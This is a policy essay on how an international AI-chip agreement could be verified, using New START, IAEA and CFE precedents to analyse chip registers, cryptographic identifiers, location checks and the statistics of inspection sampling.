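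Customs records offer a coarser check, by country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. The two figures for China measure different things over different periods, and the ownership figure excludes smuggled chips, but negotiators who started from the first would put China's initial stock at about twice the level of those who started from the second.

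### Iraq's undeclared programme

Nuclear inspections in Iraq failed in the way Koopmanschap and Barten describe. Iraq was among the states that gave up nuclear weapons under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a system known as safeguards, these states declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none has gone missing. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found it in place. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly working to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

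Inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them far wider access. One method Iraq had used to enrich uranium relied on large electromagnets. The United States had largely abandoned this technique after the Second World War, and few foreign analysts had been looking for it. The checks on declared material had worked as intended throughout. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to report much more about their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit places beyond the declared ones.

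Inspectors could count every chip in every declared data centre correctly and still miss a hidden cluster. Such a cluster runs on ordinary commercial equipment, so it would be quicker to set up than Iraq's plants, which needed years of construction and specialised imports. As Iraq did with its electromagnets, a cheat could turn to hardware that inspectors regard as too old or too weak to bother with. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards out of their analysis.

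### What wider access gives away

After Iraq, the remedy was wider access for inspectors. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that for AI, wider access could make agreement harder. He begins with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some on-site inspections were necessary. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate and how much spying it would risk, not a technical calculation. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

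His test case is an agreement between the United States and China to announce in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. To check it, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network layouts, records of how busy the chips are and details of the training itself. The monitor could also learn from these how fast the other country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. An adversary can also store reports that look harmless now and learn more from them later with stronger AI.

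Daley expects a loop to result. A government that fears spying restricts what it shares, which leaves the other side with more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. To slow the loop, he proposes "filterability", which means designing monitoring so that the inspected party can verify what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state, and he assumes that each government wants some warning of what the other is doing.

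Simply counting chips requires much less access than Daley's test case. An inspector who reads serial numbers in a server hall doesn't need to see the training code or the network traffic. But Daley has good reason to list chip inventories as sensitive information, since the number of chips at a site is a measure of what the site can do. The loop is also the biggest problem when inspectors look for undeclared chips, because they have to ask to enter places that the other side says hold none, and some of those will be military bases or intelligence agencies with other things to hide.

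### Following new chips instead

One response is to focus less on finding old chips and more on tracking new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Inspectors at these few plants could record each chip before it reached a data centre. They would learn much about the manufacturers' customers, but nothing about how a laboratory trains its models or what a military site is for. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today. They expect that if one became practical, it would still be easier to spot than the hidden clusters.

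This would let inspectors search for old chips only once, at the start, because no new ones could reach a hidden site afterwards. Any chips they missed would become a smaller share of the world total as it grew. Suppose a country hides a million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 20 million, or 5%. If the total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and inspectors register every new chip, the hidden million falls to 2% of the total after one year and 0.8% after two.

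The arithmetic helps an agreement meant to show each side roughly what the other has, but not one that caps or halts production. The total then stops growing, and the hidden million chips keep at least their 5% share until they wear out, after three to six years on Epoch AI's assumption. Koopmanschap and Barten add that better algorithms keep lowering the computing power needed for a given capability, so the same hidden chips could do more each year. A strict cap would therefore give a government more reason than a loose one to hide chips before the first declaration, much as the Soviet army had reasons to move tanks east before the CFE treaty was signed.

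## Serial numbers, movement notices and chip registers

A first declaration starts going out of date at once. While New START was in force, crews lifted missiles out of silos for maintenance, bombers flew to repair plants and factories delivered new missiles. The two governments therefore kept a list of individual items and notified each other of changes. Most proposals for counting AI chips copy this item-by-item accounting, which relies on each item having a unique number. It is much harder to give a chip a number that a rival government will believe than to paint one on a missile.

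### How New START kept its list current

The list was a shared database. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, it recorded the missiles, launchers and bombers at each base, the number of warheads on them, the dimensions of each missile type, and the position of each silo to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude (less than two kilometres). After the first exchange, each government sent a complete new version every six months.

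Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a string of letters and digits that the owner applied with its own technology and could not reuse or change. A missile's identifier went on its first stage, which inspectors could not see when the missile was in a silo or canister, so the owner also had to display a copy on the canister or near the launcher. The United States planned to use the tail number for its bombers.

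Notices kept the database current between its six-monthly versions. When an item moved or changed status, the owner had five days to report the change, its place and date, and the item's identifier if it had one. Lifting a missile out of its silo for maintenance required a notice because both then counted as non-deployed. The owner also had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, reporting the missile's identifier and the factory's coordinates, which gave the other side time to point a satellite at the gate.

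Inspectors then compared the database with what they found on site. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* gives the yearly quota as 18 short-notice inspections, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones. If inspectors found a missile whose number was missing from the database or listed under another base, the owner would need to explain the discrepancy.

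The negotiators also had to decide how to record items that were away from their assigned base. The database listed a bomber away from home twice, under its home base and under the base where it was parked, and only the home entry counted towards the limits. A Russian missile sent to the test range in Kazakhstan stayed listed at the base it had come from. A chip register would need more columns, because one company may own a chip, another house it and a third rent it.

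### Why mobile missiles got numbers first

START I required identifiers only on missiles built for mobile launchers. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol*, each side had 30 days from entry into force to list the identifier and location of every such missile. When spare missiles of any kind moved between facilities, the owner sent a notice within 48 hours of their arrival, giving their number and type, both facilities, the dates and the mode of transport. The notice had to include identifiers only for mobile missiles, so the other side could learn from it how many Minutemen or Tridents had moved, but not which ones.

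A missile in a silo hardly needs a serial number, because the silo's coordinates distinguish it from every other missile. A mobile missile leaves its garrison on a vehicle that looks like all the others of its type, so START I required extra notices for mobile launchers. The owner had to announce a relocation to another base at least 24 hours ahead and confirm the arrival within 48 hours. If a road-mobile launcher spent time outside the normal deployment area, the owner also had to report where it had been at least once every four days.

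If a satellite or an inspector found a missile that a government secretly held above the limit, the identifiers kept the government from simply claiming that it was a declared missile in transit. The government had to say which missile it was, and the other side could look up where that missile was supposed to be.

New START extended identifiers to every missile and bomber. One likely reason is that missiles of the same type no longer counted for the same number of warheads. The two sides told each other how many warheads individual missiles carried, so it now mattered which missile was in which silo. The treaty also put no cap on spare missiles, and the Arms Control Association writes that identifiers on them eased worries about hidden stocks.

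Like mobile missiles, chips have no fixed location and all look alike. With chips, though, inspectors would have to worry about a cheat hiding a shortage rather than an excess. Suppose a company declares 10,000 H100s at each of two data centres but has secretly sent 5,000 from the second site to a third. An inspector visits the first site and counts 10,000. Overnight, the company trucks 5,000 of those chips to the second site, where the inspector again counts 10,000. Moving that many chips, in 625 eight-chip servers, is hard work but possible. An inspector with a list of the serial numbers at each site would find that half the chips at the second site belong to the first.

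### A notice for every chip

The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020) gives the totals for the treaty's first nine years. Between February 2011 and early 2020, the two sides exchanged 19,852 notices and carried out 328 inspections. In March 2020 they had 1,554 launchers and bombers between them. The rate of notices was therefore

19,852 notices ÷ 9.1 years ÷ 1,554 items ≈ 1.4 notices per item per year.

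This is the upper end, because the two sides had 435 more launchers and bombers in 2011. Dividing by the average stock gives about 1.2. Both figures are rough, because some notices concerned exercises or inspections, and the 1,554 excludes spare missiles, which also generated notices.

At the same rate, 20 million chips would generate between 25 and 28 million notices a year. The higher figure is about 77,000 a day, compared with six a day under New START. It is unclear whether chips would match the missiles' rate. A chip can stay in one slot for years once installed, but before that it passes through a packaging plant, a server maker and often a distributor.

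Computers could easily handle this volume of data. A card-payment network handles more messages than this in a day, and 20 million records of a few hundred characters each would fit on a phone. Software could flag a serial number that appears at two addresses, a chip recorded as leaving one site but not as reaching the next, or a serial number that the manufacturer never issued.

A person then has to find out why. The cause may be a typing mistake, an unreported server swap or a diversion, and these can all look the same in the database. If one notice in a thousand contained an error, a register with 28 million notices a year would produce 28,000 cases. At half a working day each, these would keep about 65 people busy full-time. With one error in a hundred, it would take 650 people, more than six times the OPCW's current number of inspectors. The error rate matters more to the cost of a register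 than the number of chips in it. New START's negotiators could send difficult questions to a standing commission of the two governments, but a chip register would have to settle nearly all its cases at a much lower level.

Software also cannot detect a missing notice, because a company's entries stay consistent if it moves chips without reporting it. Under New START, satellites gave some protection against unreported movements, and the 48-hour warning existed to help them. Satellites will not detect a pallet of chips leaving a loading dock, so chip notices would have to be checked against sales records, cameras or visits.

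### Designs for a chip register

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the fullest account of how such checks could fit together. Baker presents it to show that methods with a nuclear precedent could work, and says it is not a policy recommendation.

In Baker's hypothetical agreement, states ensure that every cutting-edge AI chip on their territory has a unique identifier and other agreed features. They report each chip's identifier, specifications and location to an international organisation, and also report the machines that make the chips. Data-centre-quality chips may be kept only in factories, data centres, warehouses and elimination sites, or be in transit between them for a limited time. Baker describes the ways a state could hide large numbers of chips from this accounting and proposes checks for each.

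| Way out of the accounts | Checks in Baker's design |
|---|---|
| A declared factory makes more chips than it reports | Instruments on the chip-making machines, records of materials bought, permanent monitoring at the gate |
| A declared factory uses machines that it never reported | Searches for extra machines, checks of the building's layout |
| An operator removes chips from a data centre or warehouse | Inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips; video cameras |
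| Someone diverts chips in transit | Cameras and GPS in the vehicles, serial number checks at the destination |
| An elimination site reports chips as melted but keeps them | Inspections at the site, or a compulsory wait in storage until the chips are obsolete |
| An operator hides extra chips inside a declared data centre | Counts in the server rooms, layout checks, inspectors at the exits |

Baker credits Yonadav Shavit with the idea of choosing serial numbers at random. Shavit proposed chip accounts as part of a larger scheme for checking what the chips had been used for. The operator has to produce the chosen chips and cannot pick which ones to show. An operator could still claim that a missing chip had left the day before, so Baker suggests requiring sites to hold each chip for a minimum period before sending it on.

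He counts at least five layers of defence that would stand between a state and a large stock of undeclared chips, and he thinks some of them would each catch a serious attempt at least 90% of the time. These are his own estimates, because nobody has built such a system. He reasons that a chip at an undeclared site must either have come from secret production or have left a declared site. This holds for chips made after the agreement starts, but a chip sold earlier may never have been declared. For those chips, the design has to rely on searching for hidden data centres, which Koopmanschap and Barten found is the first measure to fail.

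A less ambitious idea is a national register. Before the 2024 US election, Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI policy, examined a scheme in which the US Commerce Department would register high-end AI chips when they are made and require a report each time they change hands. Registration at the source looked easy to enforce because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, so the government would deal with only two or three companies. But that figure covers only chips sold on the open market, and a register limited to sellers would miss the millions that Google and Amazon use in their own data centres.

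Convergence Analysis found it much harder to track chips abroad. American law has precedents for making American companies report weapons transfers, but none for making one foreign company report a sale to another. Washington could threaten to cut off companies that refused, though the group expected allies to object. Under a treaty, the other governments would collect these reports themselves. That would remove the legal problem but create a new one, because each government would be reporting on its own companies.

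Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed treaty text so far in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far surpasses humans, and they acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would run the accounting.

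The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them (above 25 gigabits per second between machines) or if they work on a job together. Scher and colleagues based the figure of 16 on their limits on training. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the amount of computation at which monitoring begins, and two years to reach the prohibited amount. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the threshold.

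Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register listing each cluster's location, the type and quantity of its chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers "where available". Governments would update the register at least every 90 days, twice as often as New START required. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

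The deadline looks too short even by the paper's own estimates. Governments would locate the big data centres within days or weeks, but moving the other chips could take longer because someone may first have to build space for them. The words "where available" weaken the register more seriously. For clusters without serial numbers, inspectors would know only the type and quantity of chips, and a company could again show them the same chips twice.

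The transfer rule is much stricter than anything in the missile treaties. Governments would announce every planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, at least 14 days ahead, and the technical body would have to approve it. Inspectors could watch the move. Under New START, a country could generally move a missile between declared facilities without approval, then had to report the move within five days.

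How much work this would be depends on the size of the consignments. If each of the roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 made two journeys, from packaging plant to server maker to data centre, that would be 1.6 million chip movements in three months from one product line. In lots of 5,000, they come to 320 approvals, which a small office could manage. Small moves would be a bigger nuisance. The only exceptions are for emergencies, so a technician who wanted to send one faulty server back to its maker would have to wait two weeks. (Chips that break stay on the register until the technical body certifies their destruction.)

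### Chips, servers or racks

The designs above mostly number individual chips, but customers seldom handle chips one at a time. H100s usually come in servers of eight. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips that works as a single machine, and Scher and colleagues list it as an example of a cluster that their agreement would cover. Numbering larger units would make the register much smaller. The table shows the reduction under the simplifying assumption that all 20 million chips come in the same form.

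| What carries the number | Items on the register | Notices a year, at 1.4 per item | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 20 million | 28 million | Hard to read inside a closed server |
| Eight-chip server | 2.5 million | 3.5 million | Owner can swap the chips inside |
| 72-chip rack | About 280,000 | About 390,000 | Owner can swap chips or whole trays of servers |

A register of racks would need about 1,100 notices a day. A full rack is also much harder than a single server to move between two inspections, which would make it harder to show inspectors the same chips twice. But an inspector cannot tell from the label on the door what is in the rack. An owner could send the working chips to a secret site and fill the rack with dead or weaker ones.

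New START dealt with a similar problem by numbering both the missile and its canister. It also used seals for bombers that the US Air Force stores at an air base in Arizona under a covering against dust and heat. Inspectors were to look inside one covered bomber of each type and put tamper-proof seals on its weapons bays. On later visits they would only check that the seals were intact.

Chip factories and server makers could do much the same. The chip maker would register each chip, the server maker would record which chips went into which rack, and later notices would list only the rack. Inspectors could open a few racks on each visit and check the chips against the list. This would keep the number of notices low while still tracking individual chips, and the companies probably already have most of these records for warranty purposes. Sealing every rack would be less practical, because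 technicians constantly replace faulty parts and would break the seal each time.

### How far to trust a chip's identifier

A missile's identifier needed no special protection. The owner chose and applied it, and the other side accepted it. Forging a duplicate would have been risky because there were few enough missiles that inspectors might find both with the same number. Duplicating a chip's serial number would be much safer for a cheater, because inspectors would see only a small fraction of the world's chips. A printed serial number can also be ground off and replaced. If inspectors instead read the number through the server's software, they rely on a machine that the inspected company controls.

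A better identifier uses cryptography. During production, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with the private key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. A cheat would have to extract the private key from the chip, because copying the label would not be enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify key extraction as the main security problem. They warn that the security features in existing AI chips may not withstand a well-resourced government.

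The manufacturer is a weak point too. A company that kept copies of the private keys, or a government that obtained them, could program an ordinary computer to respond in place of thousands of chips that are somewhere else. China would have reason to worry about this with Nvidia's chips, and the United States with Huawei's. For a treaty, inspectors from the other side would probably have to be present when the manufacturer installs the keys.

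A signature proves that the chip exists, but not where it is, because a chip at a secret site could answer over the internet. Delay-based location checks address this. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds.

If a signed reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Repeating the test from several servers narrows the area where the chip could be. Nobody can fake a shorter distance without the private key, since no signal can travel faster than light.

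Estimating a chip's location from network delay is useful for export controls, which depend on whether a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China, but treaty inspectors would need to know which building it is in. Each extra millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance, whereas New START recorded silo locations to within two kilometres. A company could move chips from a declared data centre to a warehouse across town and still pass the test. Chips that are switched off do not reply at all, so inspectors would have to visit those in storage. Scher and Thiergart point out that an advantage of this imprecision is that the owner might only have to reveal a chip's general location.

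Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have shown delay-based checks working on Nvidia H100s, which suggests that at least some chips already in service could be checked this way. Whether the industry could do this at scale is in dispute. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

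Both statements concern the Chip Security Act, an American bill against chip smuggling. In November 2026 it was one of three chip bills Congress was considering for the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills. The final text had not yet appeared.

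Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it would help a treaty less than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify, so the chips might never have to respond to a signal. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that predictable audits give the company time to move incriminating items off the site before the auditors arrive. The rule would also not apply to chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is.

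The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the bill's location features would give attackers a new way into the systems the chips run. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out any requirement for a remote off-switch. The objection would carry more weight in a treaty, because each government would be accepting a feature that its main rival had helped design.

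Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. He cites an estimate that building such mechanisms into chips would take 18 months to four years, and another four years for enough chips to have them. He also argues that chips do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, which is the standard nuclear inspectors apply. This standard would make the identifier much cheaper to secure, provided inspectors regularly examine some of the chips.

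In the meantime, a treaty could use what Scher and Thiergart call the low-tech approach, which needs no new hardware. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

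## Checking a sample instead of every chip

A register of chips is of little use unless someone checks it, and nobody could check 20 million chips one by one. New START's inspectors checked only a sample of missiles. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, and only ten of them could include a count of warheads, on one chosen missile each time. Both governments thought this was enough to deter the other from making false declarations about several hundred missiles.

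### How New START's inspectors chose a missile

New START's inspection rules kept the host from preparing the right base in advance. Under the procedures in the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the visiting side gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team of up to ten was coming, but did not say where it would go. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base. The host then had 24 hours to bring the team there and one hour to stop missiles, and any container or vehicle big enough to hide one, from leaving.

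When the team arrived, the host handed over a written list of how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The team picked a missile to inspect only after receiving the list. The host could cover each re-entry vehicle to hide its design, as long as the inspectors could still count the vehicles. At a base with silos, the team could also look inside one silo the host had declared empty, and read the identifier on every spare missile. If more than half of the base's missiles were away, the team could go to another base, or go home, without using up one of the year's inspections.

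The host had to declare how many warheads each missile carried before it knew which one the inspectors would open. Suppose a side had 700 deployed missiles and had secretly put one extra warhead on 35 of them. Each check would have a 5% chance of landing on one of the 35. Ten checks would have a 40% chance of finding at least one of them, and fifty checks, or five years of inspections, would have a 92% chance. The side would have gained 35 warheads, about 2% of the limit. A bigger gain would need more falsely declared missiles, which would be easier to find.

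A government can refuse to let inspectors in, but the other side notices at once. Russia refused inspections in August 2022, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*, and by January 2023 the United States had declared it in breach.

### How many checks are enough

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let N be the number of declared items, and M the number of them that are false, meaning that they are missing or are not what the owner declared. If an inspector picks one item at random, the chance of picking an honest one is 1 − M/N. The chance that n checks in a row all land on honest items is

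(1 − M/N)ⁿ

The chance of catching at least one false item is 1 minus that. If the inspectors want this chance to be p, they solve for n:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Baker uses this formula for chips. It slightly overstates the number of checks needed because it allows inspectors to pick the same item twice. For 35 false missiles out of 700 and a 90% chance of detection, it gives 45 checks. Inspectors who never repeated a missile would need 44.

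The parties must agree on M, the violation size, or each decide it for itself, before they can calculate how many checks are needed. The table gives the number of checks for a 90% chance of detection.

| Declared stock (N) | False items (M) | Share false | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 missiles | 35 | 5% | 45 |
| 20 million chips | 1 million | 5% | 45 |
| 20 million chips | 100,000 | 0.5% | 460 |
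| 20 million chips | 10,000 | 0.05% | 4,600 |
| 50 million chips | 10,000 | 0.02% | 11,500 |

For a given confidence level, the number of checks needed depends almost entirely on M/N, the share of items in violation. To have a 90% chance of detecting a 5% shortfall, inspectors need about 45 checks whether there are 700 items or 20 million. When M/N is small, a 90% chance of detection takes about 2.3 × N/M checks, so the number of checks grows in proportion to the stock if the size of the violation stays fixed. Raising the chance of detection to 99% doubles the number of checks.

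Some Western experts had a 20% threshold in mind for tanks in Europe. At that threshold, inspectors would have to check only 11 chips worldwide, but few governments would accept so loose a standard for AI.

The cluster limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare suggest much smaller violation sizes. To detect a shortfall equal to Aguirre's limit of about 50,000 H100s, inspectors need about 920 checks. For Miotti and colleagues' limit of about 5,000, they need 9,200. To detect 16 missing chips, the threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, they would need almost 3 million checks, and might as well check every chip. Sampling is a good way to find a large shortfall in a large stock, but finding a small one takes too many checks to be practical.

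### What the checks would cost

In 2023, Baker made the best-known estimate of how many chips inspectors would need to check. He assumed that a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, and that the world had 2.5 billion chips that could be used in a violation, far more than existed. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection.

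Baker compared this with the work of the IAEA, whose inspectors carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020 and verified about 25,000 seals. He guessed that they also examined about 140,000 other items, assuming 250 at each of some 560 facilities. His range for chips therefore runs from about a third of the IAEA's workload to three and a half times as much. He also estimated that interruptions from nuclear inspections cost about 0.002% of gross world product in lost electricity sales, and that interruptions from chip inspections would cost 0.006%, even if AI chips produced all of the world's output and each check took 100 chips out of use for a day.

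Baker himself calls these figures back-of-the-envelope, and they predate most of the current building boom. His assumed stock of 2.5 billion chips is still about 125 times the roughly 20 million shipped by the end of 2025. For 20 million chips, his assumptions give only 460 to 4,600 checks a year. His guess about the number of places to visit now looks less accurate. He estimated that there were 100 to 1,000 large data centres, and that far fewer held leading AI chips. Even the low estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite for sites above a tenth of a megawatt is ten times his upper figure, though not all of these sites hold AI chips.

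Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, estimated how many inspectors it would take to catch a forbidden training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere on Earth within a month of its end. Besides counting chips, the inspectors would examine a sample of them for signs of tampering and for stored records showing that they had taken part in such a run. He assumed a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The run would occupy only about 1,300 of those chips for a month, so catching it would require a large sample, about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

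Shavit's results depend as heavily on the violation size as the figures in the table above do. With 10 million H100s in the world, inspectors would need 77,200 checks a year to catch runs of about 10²⁵ operations, but only 6,020 to catch runs 13 times as large. He considered 10 million chips a generous allowance because it was more than five times the world's stock in 2022. Companies had shipped twice his 10 million by the end of 2025, so on his other assumptions the inspectorate would now need about 460 people.

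Shavit also accounted for the speed of detection, which a single yearly sample leaves out. If a state diverts chips in January and finishes its training run in June, inspectors who find the gap in December are too late to stop it. To have a 90% chance of noticing 10,000 missing chips each month, inspectors would have to repeat the 4,600 checks monthly, or about 55,000 checks a year. At Shavit's rate, 55 people could still do this, as long as all the chips are within easy reach.

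### When the chips are not within easy reach

The formula holds only if every declared chip has the same chance of selection, wherever it is. A computer can draw 4,600 serial numbers from a register in a moment, but the chips themselves would be all over the world. If all the declared chips were spread evenly over 3,406 sites, the number that the CFE parties declared, inspectors would have to visit about 2,500 sites, often to look at one or two chips. A single round of checks would then require a number of visits not far below the number of inspections the IAEA carries out in a year. Travel would cost far more than reading the serial numbers.

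Checking more chips at fewer data centres, as inspectors would naturally prefer, works only if the missing chips are spread across many sites. Suppose there are 1,000 data centres with 20,000 chips each, and a team checks 92 chips at each of 50 data centres, or 4,600 in all. If each data centre has lost 10 chips, the team has a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If all 10,000 missing chips come from one data centre, half its hall is empty and any visitor would notice, but the team has only a 5% chance of visiting it. A cheat who knows how the inspectors work will take all the chips from one site.

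It would help to have a cheap device at every site, such as a camera or a power meter, that would show a half-empty hall, and to use the random checks to find small losses. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, discuss live video tours in which the inspector tells staff where to walk and which rack to open. They are writing about American export controls, where the responsible agency has few staff, and they rate video below a visit because AI can now fake live video. Unpredictable instructions make faking harder. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready for use today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

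Avellar and Grunewald's more interesting idea is for inspectors to pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office, where someone checks them and sends them back. An owner who had sold a chip would have to get it back in time. Calling in 4,600 chips costs about the same from 2,500 places as from 50, so the sample could be truly random again. Foreign inspectors would also stay out of the server halls, which would remove much of the worry about spying.

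Avellar and Grunewald argue that owners would hardly notice the requests, because technicians already replace failed chips. In one American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, the owners of 20 million chips would replace 90,000 a year, and 4,600 requests would add about 5% to that. The evidence is thin, because the rate comes from only 1,056 chips, or about five replacements a year. All were A100s or H100s, and none were in the newer 72-chip racks. A two-day deadline is also long enough to fly a chip across Asia, so Avellar and Grunewald want owners to use an established courier, whose records would show where the parcel started. Under a treaty, the receiving office would have to be somewhere both governments trust. Shavit proposes a neutral site and would let owners remove storage drives before sending a server there.

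Scher and colleagues' draft would reduce inspectors' travel by requiring governments to keep chips in few enough places for monitoring to be feasible, and to merge sites if the technical body asks. One possible standard is that inspectors can reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. New START had a similar advantage, since its missiles were at a small number of bases and the two governments had agreed in advance on the airports where teams would land.

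### Faked chips, wrong records and shared cheating

A New START inspector could count a missile's warheads by looking at its front section. Chips can be harder to check by eye. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the men replaced the missing servers with dummies that carried the maker's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

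Dummies increase the sample inspectors need. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a paper on finding nuclear warheads hidden on satellites, includes κ, the probability that a check detects a violation when one is present. In the formula for chips, M/N becomes κ × M/N. If dummies fool inspectors half the time, the sample must double from 4,600 to 9,200. If they always do, κ is zero and no sample is large enough. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works, and suggest asking a chip for a cryptographic signature when its sticker looks doubtful.

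Bad records cause the opposite problem, a mismatch when nobody has cheated. If one entry in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 4,600 will turn up about 4.6 of these errors. If 10,000 chips out of 20 million really are missing, the same sample will also turn up 2.3 missing chips on average. Seven cases are few enough to investigate, and the owner can resolve most of the record errors by producing the chip or the repair slip.

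If the owners cannot explain the errors, inspectors have to rely on the numbers alone, which is much harder. They would have to tell an error rate of 1.5 in a thousand from the usual 1 in a thousand. For a 90% chance of detection and a 5% risk of accusing an honest country, they would need about 41,000 checks, nine times as many, and would have to know the usual error rate beforehand. Good records therefore save more work than clever sampling does, but American export rules do not yet ensure that such records exist. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the government's files list what companies have shipped over the years, and that the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep an inventory of what is on site now.

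A government can also divide its cheating among chip owners. If inspectors audit ten companies separately and look for a shortfall of 10,000 chips at each, the government can tell every company to divert 1,000. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one pool and sampling from that. This takes many more checks than auditing one company, so he thinks it is realistic only for the largest training runs.

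The most important limit is that inspectors can draw only serial numbers on the declared list, so a larger sample does not help them find undeclared chips. For nuclear weapons, the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) concluded that inspectors could verify declared stocks at declared sites with high confidence, but that secret stocks could still exist. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also separate checking what is declared from finding what is hidden. They rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies to find hidden data centres, but acknowledge that it is unclear how well these would work.

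Sampling can find undeclared chips only if they sit in a declared hall. To find them, inspectors have to pick rack slots at random and look up each chip in the register, instead of starting from the register. Financial auditors check in both directions, tracing goods from the warehouse shelf to the books and from the books to the shelf. New START inspectors did some of both when they counted the warheads on a listed missile and looked into a silo that was supposed to be empty.

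### How much error to allow

Under New START, exceeding the limit by even one missile was a breach. The parties could apply such a strict rule because identifiers and notices kept their records nearly perfect, and their joint commission could spend months on a single doubtful missile. A single extra missile was also worth arguing about because it could destroy a city.

With 20 million chips, the same rule would put every party in breach every day. If the register is wrong about one chip in a thousand, it is wrong about 20,000 chips. A treaty would need an agreed tolerance, a number of unexplained chips below which no party would accuse another of a violation. Nuclear inspectors work to an agreed quantity of material for a similar reason.

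The tolerance for unexplained discrepancies has to be well below the size of the violation inspectors want to detect. If the parties worry about 10,000 missing chips out of 20 million but overlook discrepancies of 0.1%, a cheater can take 20,000 and stay within the tolerance. The quality of the records therefore limits how small a violation inspectors can test for. To detect 10,000 missing chips, unexplained errors would have to stay well under one in 2,000.

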